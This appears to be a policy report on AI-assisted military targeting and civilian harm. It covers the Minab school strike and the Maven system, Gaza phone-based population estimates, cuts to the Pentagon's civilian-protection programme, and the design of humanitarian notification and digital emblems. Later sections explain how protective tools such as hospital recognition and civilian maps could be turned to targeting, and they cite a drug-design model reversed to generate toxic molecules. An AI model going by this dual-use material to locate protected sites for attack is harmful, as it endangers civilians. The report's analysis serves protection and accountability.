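In March the dominant account was that people had made the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who build target lists. He argued that software would probably have done better, because Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings and a simple internet search could have revealed it. Marta Bo, a researcher on military technology, also wrote in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that Claude was unlikely to have been the primary cause, and that the strike had not necessarily gone through the part of Maven that uses it.

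Other accounts are more open to the possibility that AI played a role. Klare writes that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the building ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, although he calls AI's role unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but does not establish that the school was one of them. The Bloomberg report is the most direct, but it relies on officials' descriptions of a document that isn't public.

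Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran. He said any use in the Minab strike would have been within the company's limits because "a human made that final call, not Claude". Whoever approved the target is responsible for the decision, but they may not have had a practical chance of noticing the error. Anthropic has since lost its military work because it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

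Most of these accounts can be true together because they concern different steps. The wrong classification predates Claude's arrival in Maven by at least eight years, so Claude cannot have caused it. Software could still have moved the site up a list, or made it look reliable by placing it beside hundreds of properly checked targets. Just Security raises the possibility that an AI tool made an old mistake look like fresh analysis. Maven's logs could help settle what role the software played if they record which list the building came from, whether the software ranked it, and how long the approving officer had it open.

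### Whether the strike was lawful

Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum separate two legal questions about the Minab strike. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) examines whether the evidence shows a violation of IHL, and *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* addresses American accountability.

There is a strong case that the US strike on the Iranian school was unlawful. The building was a school, so attacking it breached the rule that only military objectives may be targeted, whatever the planners believed. The United States holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military is enough. But the duty to verify targets applies separately. The school was a fixed building that the military had years to examine, and commercial satellite images showed its civilian use. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike*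 (2026) concludes that the strike "almost certainly" violated that duty. Lawfare adds that failing to keep no-strike lists up to date could itself put the United States in breach.

Accountability is harder, because a war crime generally requires intent. Just Security's March analysis concluded that a strike based on an old database entry falls well short of intent if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school, and that command responsibility would probably fail too without evidence that commanders had been specifically warned. It described dereliction of duty under American military law, which covers negligence, as more promising. Bo goes further, arguing that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to deny the planners accepted the risk.

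CNN's July report bears on that disagreement. A warning that a record is old does not identify the building as a school, so it may not meet Just Security's test. But the warning makes it harder to claim there was no reason to check. A prosecutor would want to know whether it appeared on this target or only on a large batch, and who chose to proceed.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States committed war crimes in Iran. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make that case convincing.

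### Speed and the time left to check

*Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, reviewed patterns of civilian harm in six conflicts, including Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. It found that AI-assisted targeting produces targets faster than people can validate them and is displacing the procedures on which compliance with IHL depends. It also found that militaries are striking a wider range of targets with less rigorous vetting.

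The White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the American campaign in Iran, or about 340 a day. The Wall Street Journal put the number at over 3,000 in the first days alone. If a hypothetical team of 50 reviewers each worked ten hours a day, they would have almost an hour and a half per target at 340 targets a day, but 30 minutes at 1,000. Thirty minutes may be enough to look at a satellite image, but probably not to find an analyst's old note in a different system.

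More targets also mean more mistakes to catch. If one record in 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would include 13 such buildings. Reviewers who catch nine in ten would miss one or two. If they rushed and caught only half, they would miss six or seven. Errors in the same database would cause far fewer deaths in a campaign of 500 strikes, even with the same reviewers.

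Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said in March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". That speed is an advantage against a missile launcher that is about to move, but it is a much weaker justification for rushing a decision about a building that has stood in the same place for decades. Most of the first day's fixed targets could have gone through a careful review before the war, when there was no time pressure.

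Speed on the day explains only part of what happened at Minab, because about seven years passed between the analyst's note and the strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that in 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Pentagon also ended its programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025. Software that generates more targets is more dangerous when a force has been losing the people who check them.

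Formal human approval doesn't solve this. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if officers simply trust what the machine proposes, a tendency known as automation bias. An officer who has approved 200 correct targets in a row has little reason to suspect the next one, and wrong entries look the same as right ones in the software.

### Phone data and the number of civilians

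In the Minab case, a record of civilian use was missing. In Gaza, the Israeli military had data on where civilians were, and officers reportedly used it to justify strikes.

In October 2023 Israeli officers showed The New York Times a system that tracked more than a million mobile phones to estimate how many people had left northern Gaza after the military told them to leave. A live map coloured each area according to how far its population had fallen. Such a map can protect people because commanders can see which districts are still crowded. In December 2024 the newspaper reported that officers had often used a crude model to estimate how many civilians a strike would endanger. The model relied mostly on phone use across the wider neighbourhood rather than surveillance of the building they were about to bomb.

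The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 had described a similar method in April 2024. According to its intelligence sources, software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house of ten people counted as a house of five. One source told the magazine that the model had no connection to reality.

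The method can estimate a district's population correctly and still be wrong about every house in it. Suppose 100 houses have ten residents each and half the people leave. The model then estimates five people in every house. But the 500 who stay may crowd together for safety, with 25 in each of 20 houses and nobody in the other 80. If a commander may risk up to ten civilian lives for a particular target, a strike on any of the 100 houses would appear to fall within that limit, including the 20 where 25 people are sheltering.

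Phone data can undercount the civilians still in an area because phones run out of power, networks fail, and young children don't carry phones. Gaza's networks failed almost completely for more than a day in late October 2023. If the software treats a silent phone as a departed resident, it will record a blackout as an evacuation. Human Rights Watch warned in 2024 that location data from phone masts is too imprecise for decisions about particular attacks. Civilians who stay behind after an evacuation order keep their full protection under IHL, so an estimate that most have left doesn't lower the duty to check who remains.

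The Israeli military rejected the criticism. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. In response to +972's reporting, it said that its information systems are only tools for analysts and that its procedures require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm for each target. The general overseeing the phone map had conceded that the map wasn't perfect.

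The military's reply doesn't fully address the reports, because an officer can assess every target individually, as the rules require, and still enter a neighbourhood average as the number of civilians inside. To address them, the military would have to publish how often officers checked the estimate against the actual building, and how the estimates compared with the number of people killed.

### What better software could prevent

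A modest fix, connecting the analyst's tool to the target database, could plausibly have prevented the Minab strike. The 2019 note would then have appeared when someone opened the building's entry. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Bo notes that platforms like Maven already include functions that flag old data and prompt staff to look for newer images.

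Warnings only work if people act on them, and the CNN report suggests that commanders did not. If a comparison with public maps flagged 5 per cent of 13,000 targets, reviewers would have 650 cases over 38 days, or about 17 a day. If an age warning appeared on 40 per cent, they would have 5,200, or about 137 a day, and officers would soon learn to dismiss them. This is a realistic worry, since American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Updating the oldest records before a war would make the remaining warnings more useful, and requiring a named officer to give a reason for each override would make the warnings harder to ignore.

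Public maps can be wrong, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. A mismatch with the map should therefore pause the strike until someone has checked the site, which would have been enough at Minab, rather than remove the target automatically.

Software could also have helped the World Central Kitchen convoy by showing the drone operators, on a shared screen, the annex that never reached them. At Kunduz, a program would have had to check both the planned target and where the aircraft was aiming.

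None of this would have protected the Idlib hospitals from pilots who bombed them on purpose. If Russian planners wanted to hit hospitals, a connected database with accurate, up-to-date records would only have made the hospitals easier to find.

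## AI tools meant to protect civilians, and how they can be turned to targeting

Connecting an analyst's notes to a target database is one of the simpler ways software could protect civilians. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a small office that advised commanders on avoiding civilian deaths, had larger plans. Mahanty (2024), one of its division directors, proposed in *AI & SE* using AI to identify objects, follow population movements in real time, support humanitarian notification, send alerts and detect harm after a strike. Mahanty also listed possible failures, including false positives, excessive trust in the software, and enemies feeding it false data.

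| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emblem recognition | Images from a drone or weapon | The position of any red cross or similar sign, with a confidence score | The force flying the camera |
| Automatic no-strike check | A proposed target and a list of protected sites | A match, a near miss or nothing | The attacking force, partly from aid groups' notifications |
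| Live map of civilians | Phone data, satellite images, reports of displacement | An estimate of how many people are in each area | The armed force and its suppliers |
| Air-raid warning | Sightings of aircraft or missiles | An alert naming a place and a time | A charity, company or government |
| Harm assessment | Strike records, news, social media, witness reports | Possible cases for a person to investigate | The armed force or a monitoring group |

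### Recognising a red cross from the air

A computer can easily find a red cross in a clear picture. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) reports a test in which a standard object detector marked the emblems on tents and trucks in an image of a mobile military hospital. One clean image doesn't show how often the detector would miss an emblem through smoke or from a steep angle, or mistake a shop sign for one. There appear to be no public error rates for this use.

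The US military doesn't require its targeting software to recognise protective emblems or aid workers, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. The article argues that engineers train these systems mainly on threats, so the systems may treat an emblem as background noise. Aid convoys can also look military to a machine, because they use armoured vehicles and guarded compounds and generate a lot of radio traffic. The article proposes a pass/fail test before deployment, which software would fail if it recommended a strike where a protected emblem was present.

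Such a test would be cheap and worth having, but it would not have prevented the two best-documented failures. The crews at Kunduz and in the World Central Kitchen strike couldn't see the markings in the dark, and a program using the same camera would have had the same trouble. *A next generation protective emblem* (2024), from the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, explores emblems that weapons could detect at other frequencies. Because a broadcast signal can be faked, the design also has to deal with authentication.

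Many clinics display no emblem. Suppose 100 clinics are working in a war zone, 40 have a red cross or red crescent on the roof, and the software finds 95 per cent of those in daylight. It recognises 38 clinics and reports nothing at the other 62. If officers read "no emblem found" as clearance to fire, the software could make those 62 less safe.

### Checking a target against a list

An automatic no-strike check mainly measures the distance from the proposed target to each protected site and raises a warning if one is too close. Someone has to choose the warning distance, and errors in the list of protected sites make that choice difficult.

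Correcting a listed site's coordinates does far more good than widening the warning zone around it. Suppose a city covers 100 square kilometres and has 200 listed sites scattered at random. A 100-metre zone around each site covers about 6 per cent of the city and would miss the Syrian health centre that the UN's list placed 240 metres from its real position. A 300-metre zone would include the health centre but still miss the hospital listed 765 metres from its real position. It would also cover about 43 per cent of the city, so planners would get a warning for nearly half their targets.

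Distance also doesn't account for all of the danger. A clinic outside the warning zone could still burn if the warehouse next to it turned out to be full of rockets. According to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* (2025), the center's staff worked with a Pentagon agency and two national laboratories on gaps in the military's methods for estimating damage, including secondary explosions, such as ammunition going off inside a target, and civilians passing by.

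### Maps of where civilians are

The Center also developed a map layer for the Maven Smart System, called the "civilian environment layer," so that officers planning an operation would see civilian life and the enemy on the same screen. It tried the layer with Army headquarters in exercises. Public accounts of the layer do not include error rates, although the phone-based estimates in Gaza showed why those rates matter.

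The layer soon had other uses. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says the model can support "targeting, fires, intelligence, civil affairs, and planning tasks". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The Center sent an artillery targeting specialist to two exercises, partly to adapt the model for warfighting purposes beyond reducing civilian harm.

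A map of civilians can protect them only if the people choosing targets use it, so adding one to a targeting system is not necessarily sinister. An artillery officer may consult it to pick a smaller shell. But once the map is part of the system, whether it protects civilians depends on the officer's intentions and orders. The Center, which had nine staff by the end of the year, could not control either.

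### Warnings of air raids

Warning tools send information to the people under attack. The technology company Hala Systems ran a well-known one called Sentry in opposition-held Syria. Volunteers reported the type, position and direction of aircraft they saw taking off or passing overhead. The software compared these reports with earlier flights, estimated where and when the aircraft would arrive, and sent alerts through sirens and messaging apps.

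Hala, the company behind Sentry, has estimated that the system cut casualties by about 20 to 30 per cent in heavily bombed areas. The figure is plausible but not confirmed, because it depends on a guess about how many people would have died without a warning. A warning system can also become less effective over time. If no strike follows nine alerts in ten, people may stop going to the basement, and even a system that rarely misses a raid could save few lives.

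Observers' logs also helped with accountability, as when The New York Times used such records to trace the 2019 hospital strikes to Russian aircraft. But alerts give fighters as well as families time to hide, so an air force might treat the observers as enemy scouts. The link between protecting civilians and aiding the military is closer in Ukraine, where an app called ePPO lets civilians report drones and missiles directly to air defences. These reports help protect cities but also make the people who send them part of a military system.

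### The American programme and its AI assistant

Much of the practical work on these tools came from one American programme, and most of its staff no longer work there. The programme began after a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military had mistaken water jugs in the aid worker's car for explosives. A year later Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which set 133 actions for the department to complete by September 2025.

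The programme grew to between 150 and 200 people, with advisers in the regional commands. NPR's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) describes how they watched who went in and out of a building to check that it was a headquarters and not a school, estimated how many civilians were nearby, and asked whether a smaller bomb would be enough. Before a campaign, they also checked and updated the no-strike list, according to Talking Points Memo's *The US Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Some acted as a "red team" assigned to argue against a proposed strike.

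The programme had problems before it was cut. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that many offices struggled to hire qualified people, and that the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the launch. The department had made progress on all 11 of the plan's objectives by February 2025 but had fully met none of them by September.

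#### The cuts

In early 2025 Hegseth, the new defense secretary, asked the top commanders which of three options they preferred for the civilian-protection programme: cutting 65 per cent of its staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or closing it. Nine chose the first and two refused all three, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a republished ProPublica investigation. CENTCOM wanted to keep all 16 of its staff and said it needed at least nine, but it had only one when the war on Iran began.

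Hegseth never announced a formal decision, but the programme's steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm. In June the Army merged the Center into its policy offices. One official called this streamlining and another "strategic sidelining", according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). Staff at the Center fell from about 40 in January to nine by the end of September. The department's annual report puts the cut at about two thirds, but its own figures imply more than three quarters.

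#### What the assistant does

That same year, the Center built an AI assistant by connecting AskSage, the Army's general-purpose AI platform, to the Center's guidance on civilian harm. A pilot version ran inside Maven. In an Army exercise called Scarlet Dragon, civil affairs officers used the assistant to check information about the civilian environment in 97 per cent less time. Three Army corps then asked for access to improved versions.

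The department published the time saved but not the error rate. The organisers of an exercise know which buildings are schools, so they could have counted how many mistakes the officers caught with and without the assistant. If the officers caught fewer with it, part of the 97 per cent time saving would have come from checks they no longer made.

*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes the assistant as a way to speed up assessments. The department's report describes a narrower use, analyzing data about civilians during operations. It doesn't say the assistant investigates deaths afterwards, so the evidence doesn't show software taking over the casualty investigators' work. The timing is still awkward, because the Center was losing most of the people who could tell whether the results were right as it gained a faster way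 to process information.

AI could also help investigate civilian harm. A study the Center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the government, recommended using AI to analyse data on that harm. It also suggested that large wars may require estimates of overall harm instead of case-by-case inquiries. An estimate for a whole campaign might improve later planning, but an aid group could not learn from it why a bomb hit its clinic.

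Software of this kind needs records, and the cancelled database would have held them. The Inspector General reported that testers had found the database unusable, so the Army abandoned an unfinished tool, but it had no replacement ready. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, according to The Intercept (2026). He also told Congress that month that only one of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties matched an American strike. If his command could not check the reports, its failure to match the others is little evidence that they were false.

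#### The Pentagon's case and the critics'

Defenders of the cuts argue that the law of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. In February 2025 the Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Inspector General that the department was complying with that law because it had appointed a responsible official and the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance and wanted the Center to reflect the current leadership's priorities. In August 2026 the department told Congress that it had "a strong record of compliance with the law of war", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026).

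The commanders' replies are the best evidence against the claim that the programme was redundant. Pointless oversight would have hurt them most, yet none of them wanted to close the programme. CENTCOM wrote that cutting it would raise the risk of misidentifying targets, and that the work had made its forces more precise and "more lethal". The Army supported abolition, but its acting secretary was a civilian appointee who was not directing combat operations.

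Critics, including Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the cuts contributed to more civilian casualties. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its 2025 campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians, 148 of them in two strikes. But the United States was also bombing much more than before, and two strikes are too few to show what the staff would have prevented. The wrong entry for the school in Minab had also gone uncorrected through the programme's best years. Former staff answer that they would have begun mapping civilian sites in Iran months before the war. This is plausible, since planning for a particular campaign gives analysts a reason to reopen old files.

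Shabibi (2026) similarly argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. People who claim that AI makes war more precise do bear the burden of proof. But rising deaths alone don't show that the software made things worse, because armies tend to bring in new targeting tools when they are about to bomb more. Comparing deaths per strike on similar targets, with and without the software, would be more informative, and the cancelled database might have made that possible.

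The programme may partly return. In April 2026 Colby proposed a staff of 70, and the commanders backed the plan, but Hegseth had not approved it by the end of August. In September a multinational group that the United States had helped found met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that no American delegation attended.

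### The digital emblem

Aid groups also need protection from hackers, as the theft of the ICRC's tracing records showed. Someone breaking into a hospital's patient records from another continent cannot see the red cross on its roof. ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes the proposed remedy, a digital emblem that would mark the servers and networks of hospitals and humanitarian organisations as protected under IHL. The emblem would not by itself show a pilot where a building is.

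The hard part is letting a military hacker look for the emblem without being noticed, since nobody planning a secret operation will check for one if doing so warns the target. Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, designed a system called ADEM to solve this. A protected server sends its emblem to anyone who connects, or publishes it in the internet's public address directory, so a hostile visitor looks the same as an ordinary one. The emblem carries a digital signature that visitors can verify on their own computers. A government or another recognised authority vouches for the signing key, which makes a forged emblem easier to detect.

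With a central list of locations, an aid group chooses who receives its coordinates, then depends on every recipient to keep them safe and up to date. A digital emblem involves no central file that could be stolen, and a hospital can remove its own emblem when a system changes hands. Every side can read the emblem, including armed groups that no liaison office deals with, so it is more neutral than a list sent to one coalition.

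Anyone can read a digital emblem, so a criminal gang could search the internet for emblems and compile a list of hospitals to extort. Attackers can also check for an emblem secretly, which removes the evidence that notification provides. OCHA's dated email shows that Russia had a clinic's coordinates, but a hacker who ignored a digital emblem could claim never to have looked for it. Prosecutors could still prove that the emblem was there to be found, but that is weaker evidence than proof of delivery.

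The digital emblem was still a project in January 2026. A 2024 Red Cross conference resolution had encouraged the ICRC to keep studying the emblem's purpose and technical feasibility. Rodenhauser reports that nearly 160 technology companies then pledged to support it, and the International Committee of Military Medicine later did the same. ICRC's *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) adds that the Global Cybersecurity Forum, an international organisation, has set up a network that will focus first on speeding up the emblem's implementation. Hospital computers are legally protected even without the emblem, just as a clinic is without a red cross on its roof.

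### Turning a protective model around

Software that recognises sites to avoid can also be used to target them. Hospital-recognition software, for example, scores each building by how likely it is to be a hospital. An air force can use those scores to remove likely hospitals from its target list, or to compile a list of hospitals to bomb. Producing the scores is the difficult part, and either use takes little further work.

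The clearest example comes from chemistry. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported an experiment with a model they used to design medicines. The model normally penalized molecules it predicted would be toxic, and the researchers changed it to reward them instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them.

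That experiment shows how easily a tool can be reversed, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous the result is. The toxicities were predictions, and someone who wanted to use such a molecule as a weapon would still have to make it, which is difficult. Attacking a hospital that a tool has identified can be much easier, because many armed forces and groups already have bombs or explosive drones. A reversed tool is therefore most dangerous to civilians when the attacker already has weapons and lacks only information.

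#### Whether capable armies need the tools

The usual objection is that capable armies can already find hospitals, which is convincing for large, long-established ones. Russian forces probably already knew of most such hospitals in Idlib, so software that recognises a hospital's roof would have added very little to what they knew.

The objection is weaker for anything hidden, new or moving. A clinic in a basement may not appear on any map, and a crowd of displaced families may gather in a different place each night. Even a powerful army may fail to use the information it has, as the Minab strike showed. But tools that would give a careful army new information about civilians would give a cruel army the same information.

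An army may be able to find any one hospital but lack the analysts to track every clinic, shelter and ambulance station in a country. Software removes that limit, so someone who wanted to destroy a whole health system could use it to track clinics as they reopened elsewhere.

#### Whom the tools would newly enable

Armed groups with drones but no satellites or large intelligence staff have the most to gain from a stolen database of protected sites. A reliable list of clinics would help a group like Sudan's Rapid Support Forces strike in towns its fighters had never entered.

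Emblem recognition would help attackers much less. A person flying a drone can see a red cross on an ambulance, and anyone can download a general-purpose object detector. Emblem recognition would be more useful to a drone that has to choose its own target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. McAvoy and colleagues cite reports of at least one case in which a drone with onboard AI apparently selected a target without human oversight. Even against such drones, withholding a protective detector would be a weak defence, because the demonstration on the field hospital used a standard algorithm. Keeping the detector out of weapons would also remove one of the few ways to make an autonomous drone turn away from an ambulance.

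| Tool | What a hostile user could gain | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Emblem recognition | Little, because similar software is freely available | Makers of drones that pick their own targets |
| No-strike database | Exact locations, including those of hidden clinics | Armed groups with drones but poor intelligence |
| Live map of civilians | Where people are gathering now | Almost any attacker, including a powerful army |
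| Air-raid warning | Which routes observers watch, and perhaps where they live | The air force they are watching |
| Harm assessment | Whether a strike worked, and who reported it | The force that carried out the strike |

Software used to search local posts for evidence of whether a bomb killed civilians also shows what the bomb destroyed, which a military planner needs to know before ordering a second attack. Witness reports may also contain names and phone numbers. Investigators need these to check an account, but a government that wanted to silence a witness could use them to find that person.

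Live maps of where civilians are pose the hardest case because the accuracy that makes them useful for protection also makes them dangerous. An outdated map is little help to either a careful commander or a hostile one, but a map accurate to the hour could stop a strike on a crowded shelter or show an attacker when the shelter is full.

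## Rules and designs for handling protective data

Before an aid group shares a list of clinics or a map of crowded shelters, it can manage some of the risk by deciding what to share, how precisely, and with whom. Once it has sent the data, most safeguards work only if the recipient's staff carry them out.

| Safeguard | If the data is ignored | If it is misused | If it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | Helps, because planners can trust it | Exposes fewer sites | Exposes fewer sites |
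| Checked coordinates | Helps | Can make things worse | Can make things worse |
| Choice of recipients | No effect | Helps most | Leaves fewer copies to lose |
| Required acknowledgement | Proves delivery to one office | Can become a permit | No effect |
| Access logs | Show where the data stopped | Provide evidence, if outsiders can see them | Help trace the source |
| Expiry dates | Keep entries current | Work only if the recipient deletes its copy | Leave less to steal |
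| Limits on purpose | No effect | Restrain a law-abiding force | Forbid onward sharing |
| Encryption | Can slow delivery to crews | No effect | Stops outsiders, not insiders |
| Set procedure after a strike | Can halt an attack and find the fault | Can expose it | Little effect |

### OCHA's redesign of the Syrian system

OCHA redesigned Syria's notification system in September 2019, the month in which the UN Board of Inquiry started work on the Idlib strikes. The Board's findings, in Hamza's extracts, describe seven steps:

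1. The aid group sends a standard form to one central email address.
2. OCHA plots the coordinates and sends the map back to the group.
3. The group confirms that the map is right.
4. OCHA gives the notification a reference number.
5. OCHA sends it to the US-led coalition, Turkey, Russia and the chairs of the diplomatic group on Syria, unless the aid group has asked it to tell only some of them.
6. OCHA asks the recipients to acknowledge it.
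7. The recipients acknowledge it.

The map check addresses mistakes like those of the relief group that sent wrong locations for 14 of its 19 sites. If the check caught nine in ten such errors, about 18 of the 19 entries would be right instead of five. In the invented example used earlier to weigh the risks of sharing, an aid group with errors on that scale needed to be 88 per cent sure of a recipient's good faith before sharing its list. With the check, it would need to be about 68 per cent sure, close to the figure for a perfect list.

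Checking a location on a map works only if the person confirming it knows the building. The Board also found that groups were working out their coordinates in different ways, and that OCHA's guidance gave them no detailed instructions. A latitude cut off after three decimal places can be wrong by up to 111 metres, and reading 35.50 degrees as 35 degrees 50 minutes shifts a hospital's recorded position by about 37 kilometres. For a large compound, an outline of the buildings would be more useful than a single point, which may mark only the gate.

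Better coordinates are also more useful to an attacker, so the safety of the check depends on which recipients are chosen in the fifth step. The old form required an aid group to let OCHA share its data with every recipient listed. The new procedure let a group choose which ones. But OCHA expected Russia to inform the Syrian government, so a group still had no way to arrange for its data to go to Moscow but not Damascus.

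The last two steps formalized an existing practice. OCHA told the Board that it already asked recipients for acknowledgements as standard practice, but the Board found that nobody had systematically required them. The redesign made the request routine but set no consequence for recipients who did not reply. Even a prompt reply is weak evidence that a site will be protected, since both American recipients of MSF's coordinates in Kunduz confirmed receipt days before the gunship attacked.

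None of the seven steps covers what happens after a strike, which was the question that had led to the inquiry.

There was little time to test the redesign. Russia left nine months later, and a truce had already stopped most of the fighting. During the heavy fighting between the redesign and the truce, an attack killed 12 people at Al-Shami hospital in Ariha, which had shared its coordinates.

### What became of the Board's recommendations

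The Board recommended that OCHA rename the system a "Humanitarian Notification Mechanism" and consistently ask for acknowledgements. OCHA was already moving toward both changes. Its 2021 procedure for Yemen uses "Humanitarian Notification System", and the redesign had made the acknowledgement request a fixed step.

The harder recommendations concerned who should receive the data. The Board wanted OCHA to notify every party directly, including the Syrian government, unless an aid group formally asked it not to for security reasons. That exception answers much of the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's objection to informing a government that had declared Idlib's hospitals legitimate targets, but it still puts the burden on the clinic. A small charity that needs its donors' approval may not want to put in writing that it considers a government likely to bomb it, and if it forgets to ask,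 OCHA sends the data. Requiring a group to opt in for each recipient would be safer, because OCHA would not share the clinic's location if the group missed a form.

The Board also wanted OCHA to involve the armed opposition groups in the north-west. Some had signed a declaration under OCHA's auspices accepting responsibility for local deconfliction arrangements and for investigating alleged violations. The Board could not find out whether they had acted on it.

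There appears to be no public account of OCHA adopting either recommendation. Russia, the most important recipient, soon withdrew. In December 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew Assad and formed the next government. Any list that OCHA had sent to Assad's officials would have passed to the rebels with the rest of the state's files.

The Board's last recommendation about the data itself was that aid groups should notify particular buildings inside a refugee camp and never the whole camp. It came from the case of the Nayrab camp, where listing the whole camp in effect meant asking the coalition and Turkey to treat a pro-government militia's positions as humanitarian.

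### Safeguards that the sender controls

A short list helps mainly because someone can check it. Suppose a UN office can reverify 50 entries a week. It could check a list of 200 sites every month, but a list of 30,000, the size Yemen's reached, would take more than 11 years. A planner who knows this has some excuse for doubting any particular entry. Gillard recommends that states authorise and supervise medical facilities, as IHL already provides. Supervision would complement the map check because a supervisor who visits a clinic can confirm that it is still a clinic, while a map shows only its location.

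Aid groups could also blur the location of a hidden clinic by giving only the 500-metre square that contains it, so that a careful force would know to look harder before attacking there. But Idlib province covers about 6,000 square kilometres, or 24,000 such squares, so even a blurred entry spares a hostile air force nearly all of its search, and a drone could cover the remaining 25 hectares in an afternoon.

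Marking each copy of a location list could show where a leak started, though it would not prevent one. The fifth decimal place of a coordinate corresponds to about a metre, which makes no difference to a pilot trying to avoid a hospital. OCHA could vary that digit slightly for each recipient, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the recipient it was given to. That might have settled whether Russia passed the Syrian list to Damascus. A recipient could remove the marks by rounding the coordinates. OCHA would also have to tell recipients about the practice, because they must be able to trust its data and discovering secret changes would damage that trust.

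### Safeguards that the recipient controls

Access logs would be most useful inside the armed force. At Kunduz, a log of who opened the no-strike database and which files staff loaded onto the aircraft would have shown within hours how far the hospital's entry had got. The force has good reasons to keep such a log from outsiders, because it also shows what its planners were looking at.

One answer is to deposit a fingerprint of the log, a short code computed from its contents, with a neutral body every day. The code reveals nothing about the log, but if anyone later changes a line, the code no longer matches. Blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common so that no single holder can rewrite it, offers the same assurance in a more complicated way, but it has serious drawbacks for notification. It proves that nobody has altered an entry, but it doesn't prove that the entry was correct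 or that a planner ever looked at it. Giving every participant a copy of the ledger is a poor way to protect the locations of hidden clinics, and entries can't expire if nobody can delete them. Bebbington and colleagues recommend using technology "carefully" to improve notification, and a dated fingerprint would provide the useful part of a blockchain without these problems.

Expiry dates suit convoys, whose details are useless after a day or two. For buildings, they make the aid group confirm regularly that a clinic is still there, but a late renewal can remove a working site from the list. If a group has 200 sites to renew every six months and its staff renew 95 per cent on time, ten working sites drop off the list each time. A force should therefore ask the aid group about a lapsed entry and keep the old record until it gets an answer. That means keeping data past its expiry date, so an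 aid group cannot have both this protection and prompt deletion. Keeping the record is clearly better for a well-known hospital, but a hidden clinic may prefer deletion.

A purpose limit would allow recipients to use the data only to spare the site. It needs one exception, for giving the warning that the law requires before an attack on a hospital accused of harbouring fighters. In *Attacks on the medical mission*, MSF's legal director, Maon (2026), argues that this warning should be specific and should go to the medical staff in charge as well as to the other side. The obvious way to reach the staff is through the contact person on the notification form. Without the exception, the limit would block a call to that person that might save the hospital.

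A law-abiding force can enforce a purpose limit by keeping notifications out of its general intelligence files and restricting who can search them. The limit will not restrain a force that disregards the law, but it still has some legal value, since it would be hard to argue afterwards that a target file citing the UN's list was a permitted use.

#### Checking a target without handing over the list

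Ordinary encryption protects location data from thieves, but the recipient holds the key and can read all of it. A technique called private set intersection lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. An air force could use it to submit a proposed target and learn only whether a protected site was nearby. OCHA would not learn what the air force planned to bomb, and the air force would have no list to misuse or lose.

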